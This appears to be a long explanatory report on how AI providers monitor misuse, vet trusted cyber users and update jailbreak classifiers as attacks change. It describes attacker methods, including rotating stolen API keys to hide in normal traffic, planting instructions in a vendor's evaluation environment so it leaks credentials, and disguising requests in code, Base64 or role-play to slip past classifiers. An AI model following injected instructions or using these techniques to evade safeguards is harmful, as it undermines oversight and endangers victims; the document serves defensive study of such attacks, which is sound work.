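The group's agents saved target lists, stolen passwords, the state of each intrusion and standing instructions, then reloaded them in later sessions so the operators could resume a campaign where they had left off. These records may also have helped the investigators, because a session that starts by loading a list of targets and their stolen passwords contains evidence of misuse that the immediate task may not show.

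Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It doesn't say which signal first exposed the group or how much damage the operators had done by then, so the case is better evidence of what looking across sessions can reveal than of how quickly it does so.

### Who keeps the conversations

Reviewing a month of conversations requires storing them. Many business customers had used AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider analyses prompts and answers but doesn't store them. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, and began storing conversations with those models for 30 days.

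Anthropic says that by default no employee can read the stored text. A small set of approved reviewers can do so in controlled circumstances, such as when an automatic system flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

For many customers this wasn't enough. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see privileged documents, market-sensitive information or safety reports, and an approved reviewer at Anthropic is still an outsider. If Anthropic also held their sensitive data, these customers would have had to notify their own clients and change contracts. Their objection is reasonable, since this kind of monitoring stores the confidential work of a great many honest users to find a few dishonest ones.

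Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on 1 September 2026 and opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Conversations must still be kept for 30 days, but they can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Metz reports in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks.

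When the software flags transcripts, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' identifiers. The report contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer's security team investigates. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations behind it.

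The stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Since the staff are supposed to review flagged transcripts, the customer may need its own copy of the conversations.

OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text.

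Anthropic's arrangement answers much of the privacy objection, but it has gaps. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists data it doesn't cover, including uploaded files, batch job results and the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. An attack that passes through one of these could leave an incomplete record. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company hasn't said how much time the monitoring covers at once, so outsiders can't judge how well it would detect a slow campaign.

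The customer's review may also be slow. On Anthropic's own platform, security teams have seven days to respond to a case. In one breach described in Anthropic's September report, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

Because Anthropic does not see the text, it cannot check a flag itself. It relies on the customer to recognise an attack, and if the customer's team believes a false explanation, nobody at Anthropic can read the transcript and disagree. This works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer has reason to investigate, but it works badly when the customer is lying. Under this system, the studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles would have received the warnings about its own fraud. Restricting the system to eligible organisations makes such a case less likely,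 and repeated alerts could still lead Anthropic to question a customer.

The arrangement also makes it harder to connect an attack on one customer with an attack on another. If someone uses keys stolen from five companies, each company holds only part of the evidence. Alerts about the same type of harm might suggest a link, but Anthropic would need help from all five companies to compare the tools and notes, as an investigator could with GTG-10007. Anthropic has also promised not to train its classifiers on these conversations, so a new pretext that appears in them can't become a training example.

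## Can a provider check who is asking?

If a user says she is a penetration tester and asks for a working exploit, a provider can check parts of her story. A passport would show her name, and her employer could confirm her job. A physical security key would show that the person logging in has the device registered to the account. These checks would not show that the owner of the target server has agreed to the test.

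Even partial checks let a provider apply different filters to different people. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with its strongest safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer. On Fable 5, Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk security work, including bug-bounty hunting, until it can better limit access to "known good actors". An honest bounty hunter can't get past this block by explaining herself more clearly, because Anthropic first needs a reliable way to recognise her.

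### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced a pilot of its cybersecurity scheme in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April it added tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Its terms at the end of November 2026 were as follows.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
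| Intended work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| General models with fewer refusals | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Also GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models |
| Specialised models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and register a hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager. Once the account is secure, the applicant can start the identity check, which includes government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

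Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the defensive work they plan to do and the workspace they expect to use. It also considers the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

After approval, the models respond differently only if an administrator has enabled Daybreak for the particular employee or project and it is turned on for that request. Customers can use it only for internal work and can't resell it or build it into a product for people OpenAI hasn't vetted.

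OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, at different access tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

Blue removes the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its refusal training in place. The small difference between 1.5% and 2.0% therefore suggests that the model itself refuses nearly all of these requests. Saebo and colleagues traced almost all the refusals in their study to providers' filters, but a filter that blocks a request can hide a refusal the model would have given anyway. To give verified users this kind of help, OpenAI had to remove the filters and also train a model that refuses less. The test doesn't show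 whether the completed answers worked, and it provides little evidence about Blue's value for more routine defensive tasks.

Some safeguards remain after a user is approved. OpenAI can still block or slow a request that looks offensive or ambiguous, or send it to another model, and the chosen model can still refuse. The company introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 with further protections. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, these include monitoring specific to cyber tasks, limits on requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure, and checks that the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation.

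Checking authorisation could help against pretexts, because an identity document can't establish that a customer has permission from the target's owner. But unless OpenAI confirms that permission with the owner, it still has to rely on what the customer has declared.

### Anthropic's Glasswing and verification programme

Project Glasswing provides more restricted access. Anthropic released Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity to a small number of partners in the programme, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The June 2026 announcement that restored the model doesn't set out entry requirements or explain how Anthropic monitors partners' use.

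The US government has also influenced who gets access. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. It was still working with officials to extend access to other American and foreign partners.

Anthropic also verifies security professionals through a programme called the CVP. One member says they were verified instantly, in a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Anthropic said it still needed better access controls, which suggests that CVP membership didn't lift the block on high-risk work when Fable 5 returned in July.

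### Stolen keys

Once trusted customers can get help that others can't, attackers have more reason to steal their access. Software usually sends an AI provider an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer making the request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen keys. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-50029 and says the targets included European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. The attacker wrote a program that found keys exposed in public software packages, then rotated among them so that the malicious requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

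The attacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. In one theft, the attacker stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions. The attacker also built a dark web service where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

A stolen key gets an attacker past onboarding checks because its owner has already passed them. The attacker's activity also appears in the provider's records as the owner's, so a ban would cut off that customer while the attacker moved on to another key. Rotating among many keys probably makes the pattern harder to detect, as with other attacks spread across accounts.

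Attackers can also sell the stolen keys or use them to buy computing power at the owners' expense. In a separate set of thefts by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels. One unauthorised seller, a group Anthropic calls GTG-50021, claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

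Hardware security keys protect a person's login, but they don't stop someone from using a copied API key. OpenAI therefore accepts requests made with GPT-6 Cyber's API keys, by default, only from network addresses the customer has approved. A thief can't simply use a stolen key from another network, but an intruder inside the customer's network might still be able to use one.

### Access through an AI vendor

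Another attacker, GTG-50020, tried to reach a pre-release Claude model through companies that work with AI providers. The attacker spoke Russian and had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms to make money.

According to Anthropic, the attacker planted malicious instructions in one AI vendor's automated evaluation environment. The environment then disclosed the credentials it held, including API keys for several AI providers. The attacker used the stolen keys in further attacks on the vendor and on unrelated targets. A later campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

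The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get the unreleased model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the attacker never compromised the company's systems, but doesn't explain which controls stopped each attempt. The case is therefore weak evidence for any particular defence, although it shows that the stolen keys didn't provide access to that model.

Separate permissions can limit the damage from this kind of theft. At OpenAI, a key from a project without Daybreak doesn't unlock the reduced refusals, and approval for Red doesn't automatically include GPT-6 Cyber. Vetting the vendor's staff and purpose would not have prevented the theft in GTG-50020, because the weakness was in how the vendor protected its keys. A provider that gives partners restricted models also has to assess the partners' security.

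### Verified accounts made in bulk

GTG-50020 also automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces. Bots completed the sign-up process, including CAPTCHAs and automated identity checks, and the attacker kept the accounts for later operations. This makes bans less effective, because the attacker can replace a banned account with one that has already passed the onboarding checks.

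The attacker also intercepted genuine identity checks through imitation verification sites that passed victims' information to the real service. As victims completed the real check, the attacker captured their documents and the verified session, and could then use that session to enter the service as the victim.

This case shows that passing an identity check doesn't always establish who will control the account. An AI provider that relies on similar checks could face the same problem. These accounts were not on Claude, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic's onboarding failed.

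Hardware keys help protect a genuine user's account after verification, but an impostor with an account can register a key too. OpenAI's requirement for a paid plan and a physical key would make large numbers of fake accounts more expensive, though it wouldn't prove that each account holder was who they claimed to be.

OpenAI's verification process has also had a technical fault. OpenAI corrected it, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether any impostors had gained access.

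An attacker might also try to persuade support staff during account recovery that they own the account. OpenAI's staff can't bypass the security settings or add a new login method to restore routine access. Someone who has lost their keys needs a saved recovery key and must wait 48 hours. These restrictions make it harder to get into an account by deceiving staff, but a real owner who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

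### Researchers left outside

Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, although a few individuals have access as exceptions. An independent exploit developer can apply for Blue, but that tier barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed advanced requests. Blue by itself also leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders already faced high refusal rates from leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Verification doesn't restrict those attackers, because they can run the models on their own computers.

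Despite this, access controls still serve a purpose. Open-weight models may be less capable than the best restricted ones, and GTG-50020's repeated attempts to get an unreleased Claude model suggest that at least some attackers want more capable models than those they can already use. But a provider should count the defensive work its controls prevent as a drawback of those controls.

Access can also depend on nationality and location. Daybreak isn't available in every region. The order that led to the June suspension applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. When Mythos 5 returned, US organisations got it first.

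Even an eligible researcher may have trouble proving their eligibility. The CVP member who posted on OpenAI's forum worked for a large company but wanted Daybreak access for personal research. The researcher reported that OpenAI rejected the application even after they passed an identity check by Persona, an outside verification service. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but it fits OpenAI's policy that support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

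Verification can make unverified users look more suspicious. In a hypothetical example, 99,000 honest users and 1,000 attackers want help with sensitive tasks. Half the honest users get verified, but only 1% of the attackers do. The verified group then contains 49,500 honest users and 10 attackers, or about one attacker in 5,000. The unverified group contains 49,500 honest users and 990 attackers, so nearly 2% of unverified users are attackers, compared with 1% of all users.

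A provider could reasonably respond by tightening the filter for unverified users. That would be harsh on the honest half of the market that couldn't meet the requirements, though those users had done nothing to increase the risk. Fewer honest users would face the tighter filter if the scheme were better at admitting them.

A legitimate reason doesn't guarantee access in an emergency. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models during the July attack because safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attempt to exploit a system, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Advance verification might have helped if it had covered this kind of work, but applying during an attack could take too long.

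OpenAI says it wants to give defenders broad access and may expand Daybreak to more regions. It is also working to offer GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals through Blue, and is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. These measures could help some excluded defenders, but the subsidy doesn't help an independent researcher who can afford the service but can't qualify for Red.

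### The privacy cost

An individual applicant has to provide identity documents, and the verified account can link their real name to sensitive security research. The intercepted identity checks in GTG-50020 show that criminals value both the documents and the verified sessions. Organisations may avoid a separate identity check for each employee, but they have to disclose information about their security work.

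Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI arranges separately, so OpenAI may still store the prompts of a customer with trusted access. If a project uses zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber, it must also use Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

OpenAI has told customers they can continue to opt out of having their Daybreak usage train its models, according to a CyberScoop report cited by The Vanguard USA. These arrangements can limit what happens to the contents of a conversation, but individual applicants must still submit identity documents.

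### A real professional with bad intentions

Some attackers could pass an identity check without forging anything. One member of the espionage group GTG-10007 had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have received bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If so, the attacker could have shown a vetting team genuine evidence of legitimate security work.

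OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse and uses them alongside other safeguards. Customers must also agree not to do dual-use work with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the scope of their permission.

Linking an account to a real person or organisation may deter some of this misuse, because the user risks legal consequences and can't easily replace a banned identity. It is less likely to deter a state-backed attacker whose government approves of the work.

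Trusted access also lets a malicious insider do more before anyone notices. A model trained to complete advanced offensive requests won't refuse much, so the provider depends more on monitoring what the user does. GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. That could help detect an insider who goes beyond an agreed test, but only if the provider knows which systems the test covers.

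## How is a classifier updated when the attacks change?

A provider trains a misuse classifier on the requests it expects, but attackers and ordinary users keep changing what they send. This change, called distribution shift, makes the training data less representative over time. For example, if a classifier was trained before attackers began posing as competition entrants, its training data may contain no harmful requests that use this pretext.

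To update the classifier, the provider first has to find a suspected attack that got through and confirm that it was one. Staff or a language model then write variants of the attack and harmless requests that look similar. The provider retrains the classifier on these examples, resets the threshold, and tests the new version on old attacks and ordinary traffic. It then releases the new version in stages and watches for anything that has got worse. A provider that skips a step may not notice the damage, because the detection rate for the new attack can still go up.

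### How a detector goes stale

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured distribution shift using dated prompts from February to December 2023. AI companies rarely share user traffic, so the researchers built their dataset from public sources, mainly JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. They used 188 archived copies of the site to work out how the votes for 76 jailbreaks changed over the year.

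They then simulated ten uses of these jailbreaks per day, which produced 3,000 prompts. About half the uses were by simulated novices, who tended to pick the jailbreaks with the most votes, and the rest were by simulated experienced users, who tended to pick those gaining votes fastest. The researchers added 900 more prompts from a collection of forum posts, which they checked by hand because many of its labels were wrong. For harmless traffic, they used 19,650 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

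A detector trained only on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the last month it missed 5.5%. Its performance declined gradually, which suggests that new jailbreaks usually had something in common with recent ones.

The decline is more certain than the exact rates. Votes on a website are only a rough guide to what people used, and the simulated attackers weren't trying to beat this detector. The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also came from different sources, so the detector may partly have learned to tell forum posts from chatbot logs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) warns about this kind of shortcut and tests classifiers on whole datasets they never saw in training.

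A sudden change of disguise can weaken a classifier much more than gradual drift. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a paper on updating classifiers after release, reports that the open classifier LlamaGuard-8B caught 50% of attacks that wrapped the request in harmless-looking instructions, 20% of those that hid it in computer code, and 12% of those that encoded it in Base64.

Piet and colleagues also assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. That is reasonable for a request to make a nerve agent, but a pretext can become more suspicious even when its wording stays the same. For instance, a claim of authorisation stops being reassuring once most attackers make it. A provider that only adds new examples would keep training on old ones labelled when the claim was more trustworthy.

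### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Paying people to label all the new traffic every week would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried having the current detector label it instead. Each week, they added the newly labelled prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, then trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far.

| Detector | False negative rate, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
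|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.3% |

Over the whole test, the detector that never retrained would miss about 42 jailbreaks in every 1,000, compared with three for either of the others. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector could still recognise most of each week's new ones, and training on them prepared it for the next week's.

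If a self-labelling detector labels a new attack as harmless, that mistake becomes training data, and the next version learns that such prompts are harmless. This seems to have happened when the researchers started with only one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month. At a 1% false positive rate, the self-labelling detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, while one that never retrained missed 2.0%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly raised the self-labelling detector's misses to 3.3%.

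The researchers also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about. Even with a full month of correct labels to start from, this raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. A detector's own labels are most likely to be wrong on these prompts. The researchers ran each of these variations only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

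Self-labelling does little against attacks that look completely new. In a test with AutoDAN and GCG, two methods that generate attack text automatically, the self-labelling detector caught only 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks that got a harmful answer from the model. It would have added most of the rest to its training data as harmless prompts.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, active monitoring, to test what a prompt does instead of how it looks. When the model gives a harmful answer, another model separates the harmful question from the text around it. The system then combines that text with ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system treats the text as a jailbreak.

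Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. It was less accurate than the self-labelling detector on familiar attacks, missing 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers in the original dataset, at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers suggest using it to show possible new threats to human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the detector's training data.

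The system would probably be less useful against pretexts. A claim to be a penetration tester might persuade a model to write an exploit, but it gives the model no reason to answer a question about self-harm, so it is unlikely to unlock five types of harm. The system missed jailbreaks that people wrote for a single purpose. It also needs a harmful answer to start from, so it can't prevent the first one.

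### Finding and confirming a miss

People still have to label some of the data, and the provider has to choose which prompts they read. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for a moderation system that detected hate, violence, sexual content, harassment and self-harm. Only 0.04% of the sampled prompts included self-harm, so someone reading prompts at random would have to read about 2,500 to find one.

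OpenAI selected some prompts for people to label at random, some because the current classifier rated them as probably harmful, and some because the classifier was unsure about them, with scores near 0.5. About 40% of the prompts selected with this combined method contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. Over three rounds of retraining, classifiers trained on these prompts improved more in every category than those trained on random samples.

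Uncertain prompts were useful here because people labeled them. The same kind of prompt made the detector worse when Piet and colleagues relied on the detector's own labels. The random sample matters because the other two methods depend on the current classifier's scores. If the classifier confidently scores a new disguise as harmless, only the random sample might include it.

People make labelling mistakes as well. To find them, OpenAI split its training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. Auditors checked a sample of the prompts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed prompts. Without such a check, a provider can train its classifier on a mistaken complaint or on examples an attacker submitted to mislead it.

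More recent systems automate most of the update but still involve a person at this point. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial classifier. Staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customer reports, internal red teaming, research papers and online forums. They confirm each threat and collect at least 30 examples before retraining begins.

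Sangfor's software looks for harmful subjects that nobody has reported by comparing each conversation with the ten most similar examples in the training data. It groups the unusual conversations and sends each group of at least 30 to staff, who decide whether it represents a new type of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. Ming and colleagues say they kept human confirmation partly because it makes the training process harder to poison.

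Fully automatic discovery can miss attacks that look ordinary. AdaptiveGuard, for example, updates itself only when a prompt appears abnormal. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it never adapted to two of six new threats, both types of misinformation, because nothing in the text looked unusual. A good pretext also looks ordinary, because it resembles requests from real students or security testers.

### Turning a few examples into a training set

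A classifier trained on one confirmed attack may learn only to recognise that prompt, or a phrase in it. In OpenAI's data, 17 of the 21 examples that contained the words "all immigrants" were hateful, and the classifier began to flag the phrase itself. The provider needs examples varied enough for the classifier to learn what the harmful ones have in common.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a language model could supply that variety. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a model generate up to 1,000 variants of each, applying the same technique to other harmful requests. They then trained an input classifier on the variants and harmless prompts and adjusted its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

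The update reduced the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average. It reduced the success rate by 93.6% for unfamiliar variants, which changed each strategy in some way, such as by using another encoding or a longer prompt. Across both tests, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on the full set of generated variants, compared with about 12% when they trained it on repeated copies of the original examples.

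Even the unfamiliar variants came from the same six strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the update would work against a new strategy. The experiment also used models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach also works only if the provider discovers a jailbreak quickly and no single failure is too serious. Updating the classifier the next day is too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

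Sangfor's commercial system uses the same basic idea, with about 4,000 generated examples for each new threat, roughly half of them harmless. One of the threats was harmful requests presented as role-play. The original classifier already caught 97.4% of these requests, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.7% of the harmless role-play. Without the harmless examples, the update could easily have increased the false flags by strengthening the link between role-play and danger.

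The software creates harmless examples for a new technique by rewriting ordinary safe requests in the same style. If the threat is a new subject, such as helping people gamble illegally, all the harmless examples stay on that subject but ask for something legitimate, such as material that discourages gambling. The classifier then has to learn to separate harmful requests from harmless ones without relying on the topic.

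Generated data also needs checking. In 2022 OpenAI found that adding a lot of unchecked synthetic text to the training data made its classifier worse. Sangfor has a model check whether each example matches its label, using criteria written for that particular threat, and sends bad examples back for another attempt.

None of this helps when a false claim of permission is worded exactly like a true one, because the same text would then have both labels.

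### Retraining without losing ground

A classifier can forget old attacks if its latest training covers only new ones. Sangfor avoids this by starting each round from the same base model and training it on all the examples the company has kept. If a new version turns out badly, the company can go back to the previous one without carrying over anything from the failed round.

Sangfor checks each new version's F1 score before releasing it. This score combines missed threats and false alarms into one number, with 100 being perfect. The new version must score at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat must not fall by more than five points. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back for new training data. One that scores between 90 and 95 gets another stage of training aimed at its mistakes.

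The five-point rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a classifier could lose five points on an old threat in each of five later rounds, 25 in total, and pass every time. This didn't happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report. The score on the first threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, was 96.7 after its own round and 96.2 five rounds later. A fixed minimum score for every old threat would still be safer.

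The same results show that an update for one disguise can do little against another. Before any updates, the classifier scored 58 on requests disguised as mathematical notation. After five rounds of training on other threats, it scored only 69. A round of training on mathematical notation then raised the score to 97.

A typical round took about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, or about 24 hours when the classifier needed the extra training stage. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a less widely used language, which the models that generate the training data handled poorly. The company reports these results about its own product. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it wouldn't learn to recognise a task that an attacker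 had split across a conversation.

The choice of test data can also make an update look better than it is. One red teamer's attacks often resemble each other, so a classifier trained on some of them may do well on the rest without learning anything more general. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers for Anthropic's second-generation system, they tested them only on attacks by people whose work was not in the training data.

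### Resetting the threshold

Retraining changes the scores a classifier gives to all kinds of requests, so a threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one. Suppose an update raises detection of a new disguise from 40% to 99% but also raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.08%. The classifier would then wrongly flag 8,000 of every 10 million harmless exchanges, up from 5,000.

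Whether the extra 3,000 wrongly flagged exchanges are worth accepting depends partly on how often attackers use the disguise. If they use it 100 times over the same period, the update stops 59 more attacks and wrongly flags about 51 more exchanges for each one stopped. If they use it 10,000 times, the update stops 5,900 more attacks and wrongly flags about one more exchange for every two stopped.

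The average false positive rate can also hide a large increase for one group of users. If attackers claim to be students, most of the new false positives will probably come from real students. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million harmless exchanges mention coursework and all 3,000 extra flags fall on them. The overall rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points, but the classifier now blocks an additional 15% of the exchanges that mention coursework.

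A provider can raise the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 0.05% and then measure how much of the improved detection is left. Without this adjustment, an update could appear to work simply because the new classifier blocks more of everything. Peng and colleagues held the refusal rate steady, which makes their results more convincing.

The provider also has to measure false positives on real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on a clean set of harmless prompts may produce a very different false positive rate with real users. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues set both their version of the first-generation classifiers and the later exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, but on real traffic the first-generation system's refusal rate was almost twice as high.

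A shadow deployment can reveal this before release. The new classifier scores live traffic, but its decisions don't affect anyone. Anthropic ran its final system this way for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. But a shadow deployment can't show how people react when the classifier blocks them. Honest users may rephrase their requests or complain, and attackers may start looking for a way around the new version.

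That is a reason to release an update to a small share of traffic first. If the classifier in the example ran on 1% of the 10 million exchanges, the provider would expect about 80 wrong flags instead of 50. That difference is large enough to notice, and only a small group of users would be affected. If the provider released the update to everyone at once, it would learn of the problem from thousands of complaints.

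Drops in detection are harder to notice after release, because nobody complains about an attack that succeeds. A fall in the number of flags could mean that attackers have given up, or that they have found a disguise the classifier misses. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that compares the internal representations of incoming attacks with those of attacks from known sources, and signals when the difference is large enough to justify an update.

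Another approach is to monitor the classifier's scores for changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), such a monitor detected a shift in 17 of 20 test settings after real jailbreaks began to appear in the traffic. This is limited evidence about natural changes, because the researchers inserted the jailbreaks at a fixed point and 14 of the detections reused the same 22 examples. One of the classifiers gave some attacks the same low scores as safe text, so a monitor that watched only its scores would have had no change to detect.

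### New weights, a new threshold or a new policy

Retraining changes a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine how it scores a request. Even Sangfor's automated retraining takes most of a day, which may be too slow when a jailbreak is already spreading. Anthropic responded to that kind of pressure in June 2026 with an emergency update to the filter on Claude Fable 5.

Lowering the threshold is much faster, because the provider only has to change one number. It can help if the new attacks score just below the current threshold, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The change affects every subject the classifier covers, including those where nothing has gone wrong.

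A provider can also update a classifier by editing its written policy, if the classifier reads that policy each time it makes a decision. An ordinary classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that take a developer's policy and some content as input, then reason about whether the content breaks the policy. The developer can edit the policy to cover a new kind of misuse without retraining the model.

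OpenAI uses a similar internal tool called Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often begins with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. This flexibility requires a lot of computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. OpenAI limits the computing power needed with its two-stage check, so a new rule applies only to content that the first classifier sends to the second stage.

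Policy-reading classifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models judged each piece of content under several policies at once and had to get every judgment right. The larger open model succeeded 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The test is strict. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better than its open models.

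A model that reads instructions may also follow instructions in the content it is judging. OpenAI tested the open models as chatbots, a use it advises against, to see whether a user's message could override a system instruction. It did so about 27% of the time with the larger model and about 49% with the smaller one. The test didn't measure how the models behave as classifiers, but the results are a reason to test an updated policy against text that tries to instruct the classifier, as well as against ordinary violations.

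| | New threshold | New written policy | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost immediate | Faster than retraining | 16 to 24 hours in Sangfor's automated system, 40 to 90 by hand |
| Main cost | More harmless requests blocked | More computing power for each check | Examples, labelling, training and testing |
| Reliability | Helps only if attacks score near the threshold | Depends on how well the model applies the rule | Can be the most accurate, but may weaken other detection |

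All three kinds of update need testing on ordinary traffic, so a safe release takes longer than making the change itself. A provider can combine them. It might lower the threshold or add a temporary rule on the day it discovers an attack, collect examples and retrain over the next few days, and then restore the old threshold. If it leaves the emergency setting in place after releasing the new classifier, it will keep blocking some honest users because of a gap it has already closed.

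## What happened when the filter on Claude Fable 5 was bypassed?

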